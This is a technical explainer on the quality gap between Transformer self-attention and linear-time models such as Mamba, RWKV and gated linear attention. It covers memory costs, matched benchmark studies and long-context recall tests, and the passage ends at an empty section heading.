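# The Quality Gap Between Quadratic Self-Attention and Linear-Time Sequence Models

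## What does a model give up when it replaces quadratic attention?

A large language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every possible next token in a passage, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To generate text, software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the architecture that almost every prominent model of recent years has used. Its central operation, self-attention, compares each token with every earlier token, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

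Since 2020, several research groups have built models that avoid those comparisons. Linear attention, RWKV, RetNet and Mamba carry a fixed-size memory, called the state, and update it at each token. Each token takes the same amount of computation however long the sequence is, so these designs are called linear-time models. As language models, they have tended to perform worse than Transformers of the same size. Researchers still disagree about how much of that gap is inherent in a fixed-size memory and how much came from flaws in early designs that later ones have fixed.

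### Softmax attention

A Transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and its attention layers adjust that vector to the token's context. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) shows why this is needed with two sentences about a chicken that didn't cross the road, either "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". The word "it" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. When a model processes text from left to right, the word that settles the meaning comes after "it", so a useful vector for "it" draws on both nouns.

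An attention layer does this by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors. The query stands for the token in its role as the current one. The key stands for the same token when later tokens compare themselves with it, and the value holds the content that later tokens receive. At token t the layer takes the dot product of the query q_t with the key of every token up to and including t, and divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the keys. It then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights:

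y_t = Σ_j w_tj v_j, where w_tj = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_i exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

with both sums running over all tokens up to t. A layer runs several such operations side by side, known as heads, each with its own matrices. The original Transformer had 8 heads of size 64; Llama 3 8B, a widely used open model from Meta, has 32 heads of size 128. The term "full attention" covers any softmax attention that reaches back over the whole text in this way.

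The exponential in attention lets a head retrieve one stored value almost exactly. Suppose a head has processed three tokens with two-number keys and, for simplicity, single-number values: key (1, 0) with value 10, key (0, 1) with value 20, and key (0.6, 0.8) with value 30. The next query is (10, 0), which points in the same direction as the first key. Without the division by √d, the scores are 10, 0 and 6, the weights are about 0.982, 0.00004 and 0.018, and the output is about 10.4, close to the first key's value. The exponential turns scores of 10 and 6 into weights with a ratio of about 55 to 1. Doubling the query's length would bring the output within 0.01 of 10, so a model can learn to make its lookups as sharp as it needs.

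Quadratic attention processes every pair of tokens, which means about 500,000 pairs for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million. During training the whole text is available, so a GPU can work on all the pairs at once. This made Transformers much quicker to train than the recurrent networks they displaced, which had to finish one token before starting the next. The quadratic growth looked harmless at the time. Vaswani and colleagues gave the work per layer as n²d operations for attention and nd² for a recurrent layer, where n is the length of the text and d here is the width of the token vectors, and they noted that attention takes less work whenever n is smaller than d. It nearly always was, because they were translating single sentences with vectors of 512 numbers. Llama 3 8B has vectors of 4,096 numbers, so for a text of 128,000 tokens n is about 31 times d.

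Attention is only part of a Transformer's computation, so its quadratic term dominates only for long inputs. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, counted the arithmetic that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 needs to process a prompt (parameters are the network's trained numbers). At 128,000 tokens, the quadratic term makes up 55% of the total, and doubling the prompt from there multiplies the total by 3.1. By the same formula, attention in the 8B model exceeds everything else at about 61,000 tokens. Training performs this computation too, followed by a backward pass that scales the same way. Developers cut their training data into passages of a set length, so attention computation grows with the square of the length for a single passage, but only in proportion to the length for a fixed amount of data.

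### The cost of generating text

Generation has a different bottleneck. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so software stores them in a KV cache and computes only the new token's query, key and value at each step. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

Its size follows from the shape of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the family, lists 32 layers for the 8B model and 8 key-value heads per layer. (The 32 query heads share keys and values in groups of four, a trick that cuts the cache to a quarter.) With a head size of 128, and one key plus one value per head, each token adds

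2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers

to the cache. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number that is 131,072 bytes per token, and a text of one million tokens needs 131 GB. The model's own weights take up 16 GB. Commercial models now accept inputs of that length, and a server handles many users at once. *MosaicKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, gives about 1 TB for eight simultaneous requests of a million tokens on the same 8B model.

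The model must also read the entire cache for each new token. Singh estimates the time per token as the number of bytes read divided by the speed of the memory. On an Nvidia B200, an accelerator with 192 GB of memory that moves 8 TB per second, reading the weights alone takes 2 milliseconds, which limits generation to roughly 500 tokens per second. With a million-token cache, each step takes 18 milliseconds, and the limit falls to about 54 tokens per second. Both limits assume perfectly efficient software. When many users are served together, one read of the weights serves them all, but each user's cache must be read separately. For the 8B model, the cache becomes more data to read than the weights at about 122,000 tokens with one user and at under 4,000 with 32. *MosaicKV* reports that attention takes 84.7% of the time between tokens at a length of 128,000 and 97.9% at a million.

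Engineers have found ways to shrink the cache. The open model DeepSeek-V2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores one compressed vector of 576 numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. It needs about 69 KB per token, roughly half as much as Llama 3 8B, though it is a far larger model. Doubling the text still doubles the cache, and only a change to the attention mechanism itself removes that growth.

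### From a weighted average to a running sum

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) made that change in *Transformers are RNNs* (recurrent neural networks), the paper that established linear attention for models that generate text. They started from the observation that softmax attention is one case of a more general method, which scores each earlier key against the query with a similarity function and then averages the values, weighted by those scores. Softmax attention uses the exponential of the dot product, but any non-negative function would also work.

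Suppose the similarity can be split into a part that depends only on the query and a part that depends only on the key. That is, some function φ, known as a feature map, turns each vector into another vector such that the similarity of q and k equals the dot product φ(q) · φ(k). The top half of the attention formula then becomes

Σ_j (φ(q_t) · φ(k_j)) v_j

and, since φ(q_t) is the same in every term, it can move outside the sum:

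(Σ_j v_j φ(k_j)ᵀ) φ(q_t)

The expression v φ(k)ᵀ is an outer product, a grid in which each entry is the product of one element of the value and one element of φ(k). The terms inside the brackets no longer depend on the query. The layer can therefore add each grid to a running total once and multiply that total by each new query, without scoring individual pairs of tokens, whereas in the first version it has to score every earlier key again for each query.

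The total is the state. Writing S_t for it, folding φ into the keys and queries, and dropping the division that made the weights add up to one, the whole layer comes down to two lines:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

y_t = S_t q_t

The first line writes the current token into memory, and the second reads from it. Katharopoulos and colleagues kept the division, using a second running sum of the keys alone. Many later models omit the division.

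The derivation is exact for any φ of finite length, but no finite φ reproduces the exponential. The square of a dot product, (q · k)², equals the sum of (q_a q_b)(k_a k_b) over all pairs of positions a and b, so φ only has to list the d² pairwise products. The exponential is an infinite series of powers, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ..., and each higher power needs a longer list. Linear attention therefore has to use a different similarity function or an approximation. Katharopoulos and colleagues applied a simple function to each element, x + 1 for positive numbers and eˣ for negative ones, which keeps every score positive. They also cited earlier work in which the polynomial similarity did as well as the exponential, so giving up the exponential need not ruin quality. But squares make φ so long that, by their estimate, they take less computation than quadratic attention only for texts longer than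 d² tokens, about 16,000 for heads of size 128.

Linear attention saves a lot of memory on long inputs. A linear-attention model with the shape of Llama 3 8B, holding one 128 × 128 state for each of its 32 heads in each of 32 layers, would store 16.8 million numbers, or 34 MB, even after a million tokens. Llama 3 8B's KV cache reaches that size after 256 tokens and grows with every token after that.

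Linear attention updates a state token by token, like a recurrent network, but it avoids slow sequential training because the state is a plain sum. What a stretch of text contributes to the sum does not depend on what came before, so a GPU can process many stretches at once and add up the results. However, *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023) points out that the fully parallel version of the formula computes the whole grid of token pairs and is quadratic again. The usual compromise is to cut the text into chunks, use the parallel version inside each chunk, and pass the state from one chunk to the next.

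Katharopoulos and colleagues reported results close to a Transformer's on image generation and speech recognition, and generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Neither application was language modelling, where plain linear attention has done worse. *Gated Slot Attention for Efficient Linear-Time Sequence Modeling* (2024), which proposes a successor, takes it as established that the basic version underperforms softmax attention on various tasks.

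### What the sum leaves out

The toy head from before shows why. Its state is the sum of the three values, each multiplied by its key: 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0, 1) + 30 × (0.6, 0.8) = (28, 44). Reading it with the query (1, 0), which matches the first key exactly, gives 28, while the stored value was 10 and softmax attention returned 10.4.

Part of the error comes from the missing normalisation. Softmax weights always add up to one, so the output stays within the range of the stored values, whereas a bare sum grows with the length of the text. Restoring the division, as in the 2020 design, brings the answer down from 28 to 17.5. The rest of the error comes from a lack of sharpness. The third key overlaps with the query by 0.6, and linear attention lets its value of 30 through in that proportion. Lengthening the query does not help, because the extra length multiplies the top and bottom of the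 fraction equally and cancels out. In softmax attention, the same change would have reduced the third token's weight to nearly zero.

Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) compare several recent designs in *Linear Attention Architectures* and identify this kind of interference as the central failure of the basic version. Perpendicular keys, like the first two in the example, do not interfere with each other. But real keys overlap and the state has a fixed size, so every additional token adds interference. The two-line update never removes old content, so an association from the first page is still in the sum on the last. Most successors address this either by letting old content fade or by writing only the part of a new value that the memory does not already return for its key.

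A better update rule cannot restore access to individual tokens. Many different combinations of keys and values add up to (28, 44), and the state alone does not show which of them occurred. A KV cache keeps every token as a separate entry, so full attention can determine which tokens are relevant once the query arrives. A linear-time model has to compress the tokens before the later text shows which ones matter. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to language-model architectures, notes that the few attention layers in current hybrid models can revisit particular tokens, but the recurrent layers between them still work from a compressed past.

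How much this matters depends on the text. A summary of the earlier text may work as well as the full text when the next word follows from the topic and the last few sentences. But if the next word is a phone number from forty pages back, the summary must have kept that exact number when it could have kept other details instead.

### RetNet, RWKV and Mamba

The other well-known linear-time models started from different ideas but have moved towards the same design. RetNet is the closest to the derivation above. *Retentive Network* (2023) presents it as a successor to the Transformer with three equivalent forms (parallel, recurrent and chunk by chunk). Its main addition to linear attention is that old content fades at a fixed rate. RWKV grew out of an earlier attempt to avoid comparing queries with keys, and it gave each channel of its memory (each position in the vector) its own rate of fading.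 The survey *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) describes RWKV's seventh version as using a generalised form of the delta rule, the "write only the difference" update, which makes it similar to the newer kinds of linear attention.

Mamba comes from state space models, which engineers first developed in control theory to describe systems that change over time. It improved on earlier models of that type by making the update depend on the current token, so the network can take in some inputs and ignore others. The original Mamba could not be written as the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do fastest. Mamba-2 fixed this by adopting an update much like linear attention's, but according to Fichtl and colleagues, this slightly reduced what the layer can express.

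According to the survey, older recurrent networks had three weaknesses: their training signals faded or blew up over long texts, their training could not be parallelized much, and their memory did not grow with the input. The new family has largely dealt with the training problems but keeps the fixed-size memory by design. Results for one member are therefore often informative about the others, although details such as the rule for how memory fades can change the results considerably.

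### Measuring a quality gap

The usual measure of quality is perplexity, the N-th root of the inverse of the probability that a model assigns to an unseen test text of N tokens. Lower is better. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a language with three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text. One that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", roughly as though it were choosing among 1.89 equally likely words. Many papers instead report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a difference of 0.02 in loss is about a 2% difference in perplexity.

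Perplexity falls when a model uses more context. On text from the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report perplexities of 962 for a simple statistical model that ignores the preceding words, 170 for one that uses the last word and 109 for one that uses the last two. They warn that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, and that a lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a task. The second warning matters a good deal here because perplexity averages over every token, so failures on a handful of lookups may barely change it.

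Most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. According to the 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the result depends mainly on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the computing power spent. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers therefore run matched comparisons, in which they train the competing designs themselves at the same size and on the same data, and change only the part under study. Cerruti and colleagues did this with models of 350 million parameters, each trained on 15 billion tokens. They found that the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training, can also confound the comparison, since switching from the common AdamW to the newer Muon lowered the loss in every matched setting they tried.

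Comparisons between finished products rarely meet this standard. The developers of Ling 2.5, a Chinese model in which most layers are linear, report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens. Both models have about a trillion parameters in total, but Raschka notes that they differ in how many are active at once and in much else about their design, so the figure doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the linear layers.

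How a linear-time model compares with quadratic attention can depend on what the experiment holds equal. Matching parameters and training tokens tests how well each architecture learns from the same material. Matching compute lets the more efficient architecture benefit from its savings, which can reverse the ranking. Fichtl and colleagues cite the developers of MiniMax-01, who reported that with the same compute, their linear layers allowed more parameters and more training tokens, and reached a lower loss than softmax attention.

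## Do linear-time models still trail Transformers on standard benchmarks?

On the multiple-choice tests that most papers report, the best pure linear models now score about as well as Transformers of the same size, and often slightly better. Developers of linear-time models had made similar claims by 2023, but their experiments were small. The better evidence comes from a few expensive training runs published since 2024.

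### Early claims of parity

The first linear attention models trailed Transformers even on short text. Fichtl and colleagues note that one of them, the Performer, did worse at generating text from left to right than at filling in masked words, and they no longer count this early group among the competitive designs. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Mamba-3* that three later models, H3, RetNet and Megalodon, "noticeably underperformed Transformers" as language models.

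Claims for linear-time models became stronger from 2023. In *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say recurrent models began to rival Transformers of equal size and training compute that year, with RWKV-4. The Mamba and Mamba-2 papers reported accuracy equal to or above that of Transformers for models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Developers had also built larger models that mixed Mamba with attention, but had not compared them with Transformers trained on the same data. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) pointed out that every controlled comparison until then had used fewer than 3 billion parameters and less than a trillion tokens.

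### NVIDIA's comparison at 8 billion parameters

Waleffe's group, based mainly at NVIDIA, trained a Transformer, a Mamba and a Mamba-2 model with about 8 billion parameters each. All three trained on the same text (70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code) in passages of 4,096 tokens. The Transformer had 32 layers, each with attention and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The Mamba models had no feed-forward blocks, so they used 56 layers to reach nearly the same number of parameters. The group ran the comparison with 1.1 trillion training tokens and again with 3.5 trillion, but left the original Mamba out of the longer run because it trained almost three times more slowly than Mamba-2.

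Scoring software for multiple-choice benchmarks usually treats the answer to which a model gives the highest probability as its choice. After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, the Transformer averaged 67.9% on five such tests of common sense and school science, while Mamba averaged 68.1% and Mamba-2 averaged 68.6%. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 averaged 70.6% and the Transformer 68.1%.

The exception was MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions with four options each, where guessing would score 25%. In the common five-shot setup, which puts five solved questions in the prompt before the real one, the Transformer scored 46.3% after training on 1.1 trillion tokens, compared with 28.0% for Mamba and 29.2% for Mamba-2.

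The standard prompt lists the four answers under the letters A to D, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters. Waleffe and colleagues then tried a "cloze" version, in which the prompt contains only the question and the software compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. The gap almost vanished, with Mamba scoring 39.3%, the Transformer 39.2% and Mamba-2 38.2%. The researchers concluded that the Mamba models had stored the same knowledge but struggled with the standard format, which requires a model to connect an answer's content with its letter.

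Longer training nearly closed the gap in the standard format too. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 48.7% against the Transformer's 50.1% with five examples, and led by 47.3% to 45.7% with none. The extra tokens may not explain the whole recovery, since the longer runs also used batches four times as large and a peak learning rate three times as high. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.)

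More training did not help on Phonebook, a test in which the model receives a list of names and phone numbers and must give the number for one of the names. The Transformer answered almost perfectly for lists up to its training length of 4,096 tokens. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at around 500 tokens, and Mamba-2 still failed at that length after 3.5 trillion tokens of training.

The study also included a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 feed-forward layers. After the longer run, the hybrid averaged 55.8% over 12 benchmarks, compared with 54.7% for pure Mamba-2 and 53.2% for the Transformer. The hybrid beat the Transformer on all 12. Pure Mamba-2 beat the Transformer on most, but trailed it on five-shot MMLU, RACE (a reading-comprehension test) and SQuAD (which asks questions about a passage in the prompt).

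These results made it hard to argue that linear models were uniformly weaker. However, they came from single runs, and the researchers trained every architecture with the same settings, after smaller trials had suggested that Mamba and Transformers work best with similar ones. Shared settings can still favor one architecture.

### Sixty-four tuned runs

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, carried out a larger and more tightly controlled comparison at Meta. It consists of 64 models trained from scratch, with results public since December 2025 and a full paper that followed in November 2026. The models have 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are Transformers built like Llama, and 48 are pure linear models of three kinds:

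- Mamba-2.
- Gated linear attention (GLA), which lets the state fade by learned factors and then adds each new key-value pair.
- Gated DeltaNet (GDN), which combines fading with the delta rule.

Half of the runs add Canon layers, which mix each token with the three before it. All but four of the models trained on a trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, web text that NVIDIA filtered for quality and rewrote with the help of a language model. The other four, all small Transformers, trained on two trillion.

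Allen-Zhu searched a wide range of learning rates for each design, then ran the full training at the best two or three. One 8B run takes about 40,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $100,000, so the budget was spent on trying different learning rates rather than repeating runs with new random starting values. The tuning seems to have produced a strong baseline. On ten benchmarks that NVIDIA also reports, the plain 8B Llama averaged about 62.6%, while NVIDIA's own Transformer of the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of tokens, averaged 60.1%.

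The linear models also needed adjusting before they could be compared with one another, because their published versions differ in state size and in how they divide parameters between layers. If d is the width of the token vectors, GLA by default has 4d² parameters per block in its recurrent layer and 8d² in the feed-forward part, whereas GDN has 6d² in each. Mamba-2 has no feed-forward part and uses twice as many recurrent layers. In one common software library, the default state holds 256d numbers per block in GLA, 384d in GDN and 512d in Mamba-2. If GDN beats GLA under those defaults, the cause could be its update rule, its extra recurrent parameters or its larger state.

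Allen-Zhu divided the parameters the same way in all three and gave each a state of 256d numbers per block. At 8B, that is about 33.6 million numbers across 32 layers, as many as Llama 3 8B's KV cache holds after 512 tokens. Matching Mamba-2 to the others meant replacing every second recurrent layer with a feed-forward block, so the results apply to that variant, not to the published architecture.

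GLA and GDN both include an output gate, a learned factor that scales each channel of the layer's output. In the aligned models, the gate's matrix would take up a third of the recurrent layer's parameters. Allen-Zhu also replaced this matrix with a product of two thin matrices that needs less than 1% as many parameters, and reallocated the saved parameters to the rest of the layer. The improved versions are called GLA5 and GDN2.

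The main score is average accuracy over 13 standard benchmarks, including MMLU, with no solved examples in the prompt. The scores below are for models without Canon layers, trained on a trillion tokens. The last two columns give MMLU accuracy and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, at 8B.

| Model | 1.3B average | 3B average | 8B average | 8B MMLU | 8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
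| Llama | 57.7 | 62.3 | 66.9 | 60.6 | 9.60 |
| Mamba-2 | 58.1 | 62.4 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 9.36 |
| GLA5 | 56.9 | 63.0 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 9.47 |
| GDN2 | 58.0 | 63.7 | 68.0 | 63.1 | 9.38 |

The linear models have better averages than Llama in eight of the nine comparisons, all except GLA5 at 1.3B. At 8B, their perplexity is also 1% to 3% lower than Llama's.

It is less clear that the linear architectures are better, because several remaining differences between the two groups favour them. The linear models were trained with smaller batches and took two to three times as many optimiser steps over the same number of tokens, about 480,000 against 160,000 at 8B. The smaller linear models were also trained on longer passages, 16,384 tokens at 1.3B and 12,288 at 3B, compared with 4,096 for every Transformer. At those two sizes, the linear models were tried at three learning rates and the Transformers at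 two. The table takes the best learning rate for each benchmark separately, so an extra attempt can only raise the result.

These advantages make a one-point lead for the linear models less convincing, just as Allen-Zhu notes that they make any remaining weakness more convincing. All three linear designs also include a short convolution, which plain Llama lacks. When Allen-Zhu added Canon layers to every model, Llama rose to 67.7 at 8B, compared with 67.2 for Mamba-2, 68.0 for GLA5 and 68.2 for GDN2. With or without Canon layers, the best and worst 8B architectures differ by about one point, which supports parity better than it supports a lead for the linear models.

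On MMLU with no examples, Allen-Zhu's Mamba-2 leads the Transformer by one point. NVIDIA's Mamba-2, trained on almost the same number of tokens, had trailed its Transformer by 9 points with no examples and by 17 with five. The number of examples therefore cannot fully explain the difference between the studies. Allen-Zhu's version has feed-forward blocks, was trained on a dataset that NVIDIA had found to produce higher scores than two other popular ones, and used peak learning rates of 0.002 and 0.003, compared with 0.0001 in NVIDIA's shorter run. Because all of these changed at once, the cause of the improvement is unclear, but NVIDIA's early MMLU lag was at least not an unavoidable result of using a fixed-size memory.

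### Why small runs cannot rank architectures

Few academic groups can afford to train on a trillion tokens per run. A typical architecture paper uses models with about 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and the comparison by Cerruti and colleagues was smaller still. To test how reliable such runs are, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data (*Physics of Language Models*, Part 4.1). Accuracy varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), by 3 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), and by 1 to 3 on the other multiple-choice tests. It varied by as much as 8 or 9 points on tasks where the model writes out an answer found in a document. The variation was similar when only the starting parameters changed.

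Architecture papers often report gains of about 2 points, which is well within that range. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the noise, and repeated runs would reduce it further, but most papers train each model once. In Allen-Zhu's larger runs, MMLU accuracy also moved by 2 to 3 points between successive checkpoints of the same run, so a final score depends partly on when training stopped.

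The models in small runs have also barely learned some of the skills being tested, and repeating the runs would not fix that. In one of Allen-Zhu's tests, the prompt gives three people's birth years, states that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Every 1.3B model scored between 30% and 36%, and random guessing would score 33%. Two architectures that both score at chance level will get about the same score even if one of them would learn the skill much faster with more training.

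A small experiment can miss a real difference between architectures, as happened with Canon layers. At 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, their benefit to Transformers was smaller than the variation between seeds. In the later runs, which used better data and at least ten times as many tokens, the worst Transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them at every size and token budget. Allen-Zhu could not tell which change made the difference visible.

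### Mamba-3 and RWKV-7

Mamba-3 is the most prominent recent design to be compared with a Transformer under matched conditions at the smaller scale. Lahoti and colleagues trained it alongside a Transformer, Mamba-2 and GDN at four sizes from 180 million to 1.5 billion parameters, using 100 billion tokens and the same training procedure for every model. At the largest size, average scores across seven benchmarks were 55.4% for the Transformer, 55.7% for Mamba-2, 55.8% for GDN and 56.4% for the basic Mamba-3. The Transformer had the lowest average at every size, tied with Mamba-2 at 440 million parameters.

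Allen-Zhu's measurements suggest that gaps of 0.3 to 1 point could come from the random seed. A second version of Mamba-3 did better. At each token it writes four vectors into the state instead of one and also reads out four, without making the state larger. Its feed-forward blocks are slightly narrower to keep the parameter count equal. It reached 57.6% at 1.5 billion parameters and led the Transformer by 0.7 to 2.5 points at all four sizes. A lead at every size is unlikely to be chance, although the Transformer was a baseline in the Mamba-3 paper and may not have received as much care as in Allen-Zhu's runs.

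*Flash PD-SSM* (2026) describes a state space model trained at 100 and 230 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, which is far too little training to rank designs. The pure model fell behind mainly on LAMBADA, which depends on recalling words from the passage, and adding attention layers closed that gap.

RWKV-7 has a much larger training budget but no matched Transformer for comparison. Its 2.9-billion-parameter model averaged 71.5% over nine English benchmarks, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, a Transformer, averaged 71.4%, although RWKV-7 had trained on 5.6 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. But the two models learned from different data, and RWKV-7 did not start from scratch. To save compute, Peng's team converted older RWKV-6 checkpoints to the new design and continued training, and the model saw some documents two or three times.

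The average also hides a large gap on MMLU, where RWKV-7 scored 55.0% and Qwen2.5 scored 65.7%. That gap is weak evidence about architecture, because two much smaller Transformers of similar size differ by more than 20 points. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 47.8%, while SmolLM2, a Transformer with 0.36 billion parameters, scored 26.3%, barely above guessing and almost the same as the 0.4-billion-parameter RWKV-7 at 26.1%. Differences in training data and the number of training tokens could easily account for RWKV-7's lag.

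In case benchmark questions had leaked into training data, Peng and colleagues also measured how far each model could compress text written after January 2025, including scientific papers, computer code, news and fiction. A model that predicts text well can compress it into less space, so this measure is closely related to perplexity. RWKV-7 compressed the collection to 7.74% of its original size, behind Qwen2.5-3B at 7.66% and Llama 3.2 3B at 7.57%. It was ahead of both on fiction and clearly behind on code. Python files shrank to 5.16% of their size with RWKV-7 and to 4.15% with either Transformer. This pattern could come from the mix of training data as readily as from the architecture.

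### What these benchmarks measure

Most of the 13 benchmarks in Allen-Zhu's average test general knowledge and common sense. The model has to choose which of two household methods would work, how an everyday scene is likely to continue, or which answer to a school science question is correct. A few benchmarks, such as LAMBADA and RACE, include a passage to read. In most of the others, the prompt is short and the model relies on what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights rather than its state or KV cache, so a fixed-size memory is hardly a handicap.

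Linear models may even have an advantage in storing knowledge. Allen-Zhu measured this in Part 4.1 with invented biographies, whose facts could not have appeared in other training data. The biographies gave details such as birth date, university and employer, worded in many different ways. The models, all under 100 million parameters, trained on between 50,000 and 2 million biographies, each shown 100 times. Allen-Zhu used next-token probabilities to calculate how many bits of these facts each model stored per parameter. With Canon layers in every architecture, Mamba-2, GLA and GDN stored about 40% more per parameter than Transformers. Allen-Zhu suggests that the recurrent structure is well suited to linking one item with another, and that training finds such solutions easily in practice.

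The experiment deliberately limits training to 100 exposures, so it measures how quickly an architecture learns facts as well as how many it could eventually store. Real web text also repeats most facts far less evenly than the biographies do. Still, storing knowledge faster would help on the kind of test that makes up most of the benchmark average, and it could offset a weakness elsewhere.

Among Allen-Zhu's 8B models with Canon layers trained at a learning rate of 0.002, GDN2 averaged 67.9 across 13 benchmarks and the Transformer averaged 67.1. However, GDN2 was much less reliable at recalling a birth year stated about 2,000 tokens earlier in the prompt.

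## Which tests still separate the two?

### Recalling a stated birth year

The birth-year test is one of the clearest ways to separate linear models from Transformers that score alike on standard benchmarks. Allen-Zhu wrote prompts containing five sentences of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", with random names and five different years between 1950 and 2009. The prompt ends by repeating the sentence about the first person named, without the year, which the model has to fill in. Unrelated Wikipedia text separates the five sentences, and only the amount of this filler varies. Picking one of the five years at random would give 20% accuracy.

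The question is about the first person in the prompt because a model could answer about the last one by copying the nearest year, without matching the name. Birth years suit the test because web text is full of sentences that give them, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to cause errors, and because these sentences blend into the surrounding encyclopedia article. Allen-Zhu also tried cities, college names and full birth dates, and the linear models' recall remained imperfect.

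The table shows accuracy at 8 billion parameters, with 1,000 prompts at each length. The linear models are Mamba-2, GLA5 and GDN2, each with and without Canon layers.

| Filler (tokens) | Linear models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | 94.9% to 98.2% | at least 99.5% |
| 2,000 | 68.2% at best | above 97% |
| 4,000 | 50.2% at best | 94.6% with Canon layers |

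Every model is almost perfect without filler, so the linear models can clearly process the question and hold five names and years for a short time. Their accuracy then falls within a few pages. The 2,000-token row is the cleanest evidence, because a prompt of that length fits easily within the passages every model trained on. The smaller linear models had even trained on passages three or four times as long as the Transformers', yet none of them exceeded 73.3% at this length. The delta rule gave no consistent advantage. With Canon layers and 2,000 tokens of filler, GDN2 scored 54.9% to GLA5's 71.4% at 3B, and 68.2% to GLA5's 66.6% at 8B.

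The 4,000-token row is harder to interpret because the five sentences and the question can push the prompt past 4,096 tokens, the training length of all the Transformers and of the 8B linear models. A Transformer's accuracy past its training length depends heavily on how it encodes the positions of tokens, and the Canon version uses a different encoding from plain Llama. At 1.3B, the Transformer with Canon layers scored 93.1% and the plain one only 39.8%. With 5,000 tokens of filler, the plain Transformers scored between 0% and 2.6%, below the best linear models, whose accuracy declines more gradually.

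Linear models get better at the task as they grow. With 500 tokens of filler, the weakest linear model scored 72.5% at 1.3B and 94.9% at 8B. Allen-Zhu does not rule out that ten times as much training text, or a better mix of it, would make them reliable within 4,000 tokens. The test therefore shows that linear models learn this skill more slowly from the same web text, not that they cannot learn it. It also covers only base models, which have not had the further training used to turn them into products. Only the Transformer weights are public, so outside researchers would have to retrain the linear models to check the result.

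### Why needle tests miss the gap

In the most common test of long-context recall, a model must report the content of one sentence (the needle) hidden in a long text (the haystack). *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a collection of long-context tests from NVIDIA, hides needles such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" in essays or repeated filler sentences. Linear models score almost perfectly on this test. Allen-Zhu ran it on the same models that took the birth-year test, and every one scored at least 99.4% with 500 tokens of text. The 8B Mamba-2 and GDN2 scored 100% on one version at 8,000 tokens, about twice their training length.

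Allen-Zhu attributes the difference to how conspicuous the needle is. A linear model must choose what to keep before it sees the question. A sentence about magic numbers in the middle of an essay is an obvious thing to keep, whereas a birth year in an encyclopedia article looks like the text around it. Allen-Zhu's tests with other facts support this account, since only the artificial needles hid the weakness.

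The two tests also differ in how many facts they contain, and that matters too. RULER has harder versions with several needles. Waleffe and colleagues ran them on the 8B Mamba-2 and Transformer that they had trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with texts of about 4,000 tokens:

| Needle test | Mamba-2 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One needle (three versions) | 100%, 98%, 83% | 100%, 100%, 75% |
| Needles with different keys, one requested (three versions) | 40%, 14%, 6% | 99.5%, 94%, 58% |
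| Several numbers under one key, all requested | 35% | 97% |
| Several keys, several requested | 49% | 95% |

With one needle the two models are about equal. Adding a few similar sentences opens a gap of 50 points or more, because the model must now store which number belongs to which key. Hsieh and colleagues describe the hardest case as a haystack made entirely of other needles. The same pattern appears in *How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?* (2024), where a 3-billion-parameter RWKV averaged 94.7% on a single needle across seven positions in the text, but 39.7% on RULER's wider set of tasks.

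Single-needle tests do not distinguish Transformers from one another either. Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 long-context models, and nearly all found single needles almost perfectly but lost accuracy on the other tasks as the text grew. The test is still a useful first check, because a model that fails it has a serious problem with long texts, but we can infer very little about ordinary recall from a perfect score.

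### Many lookups at once

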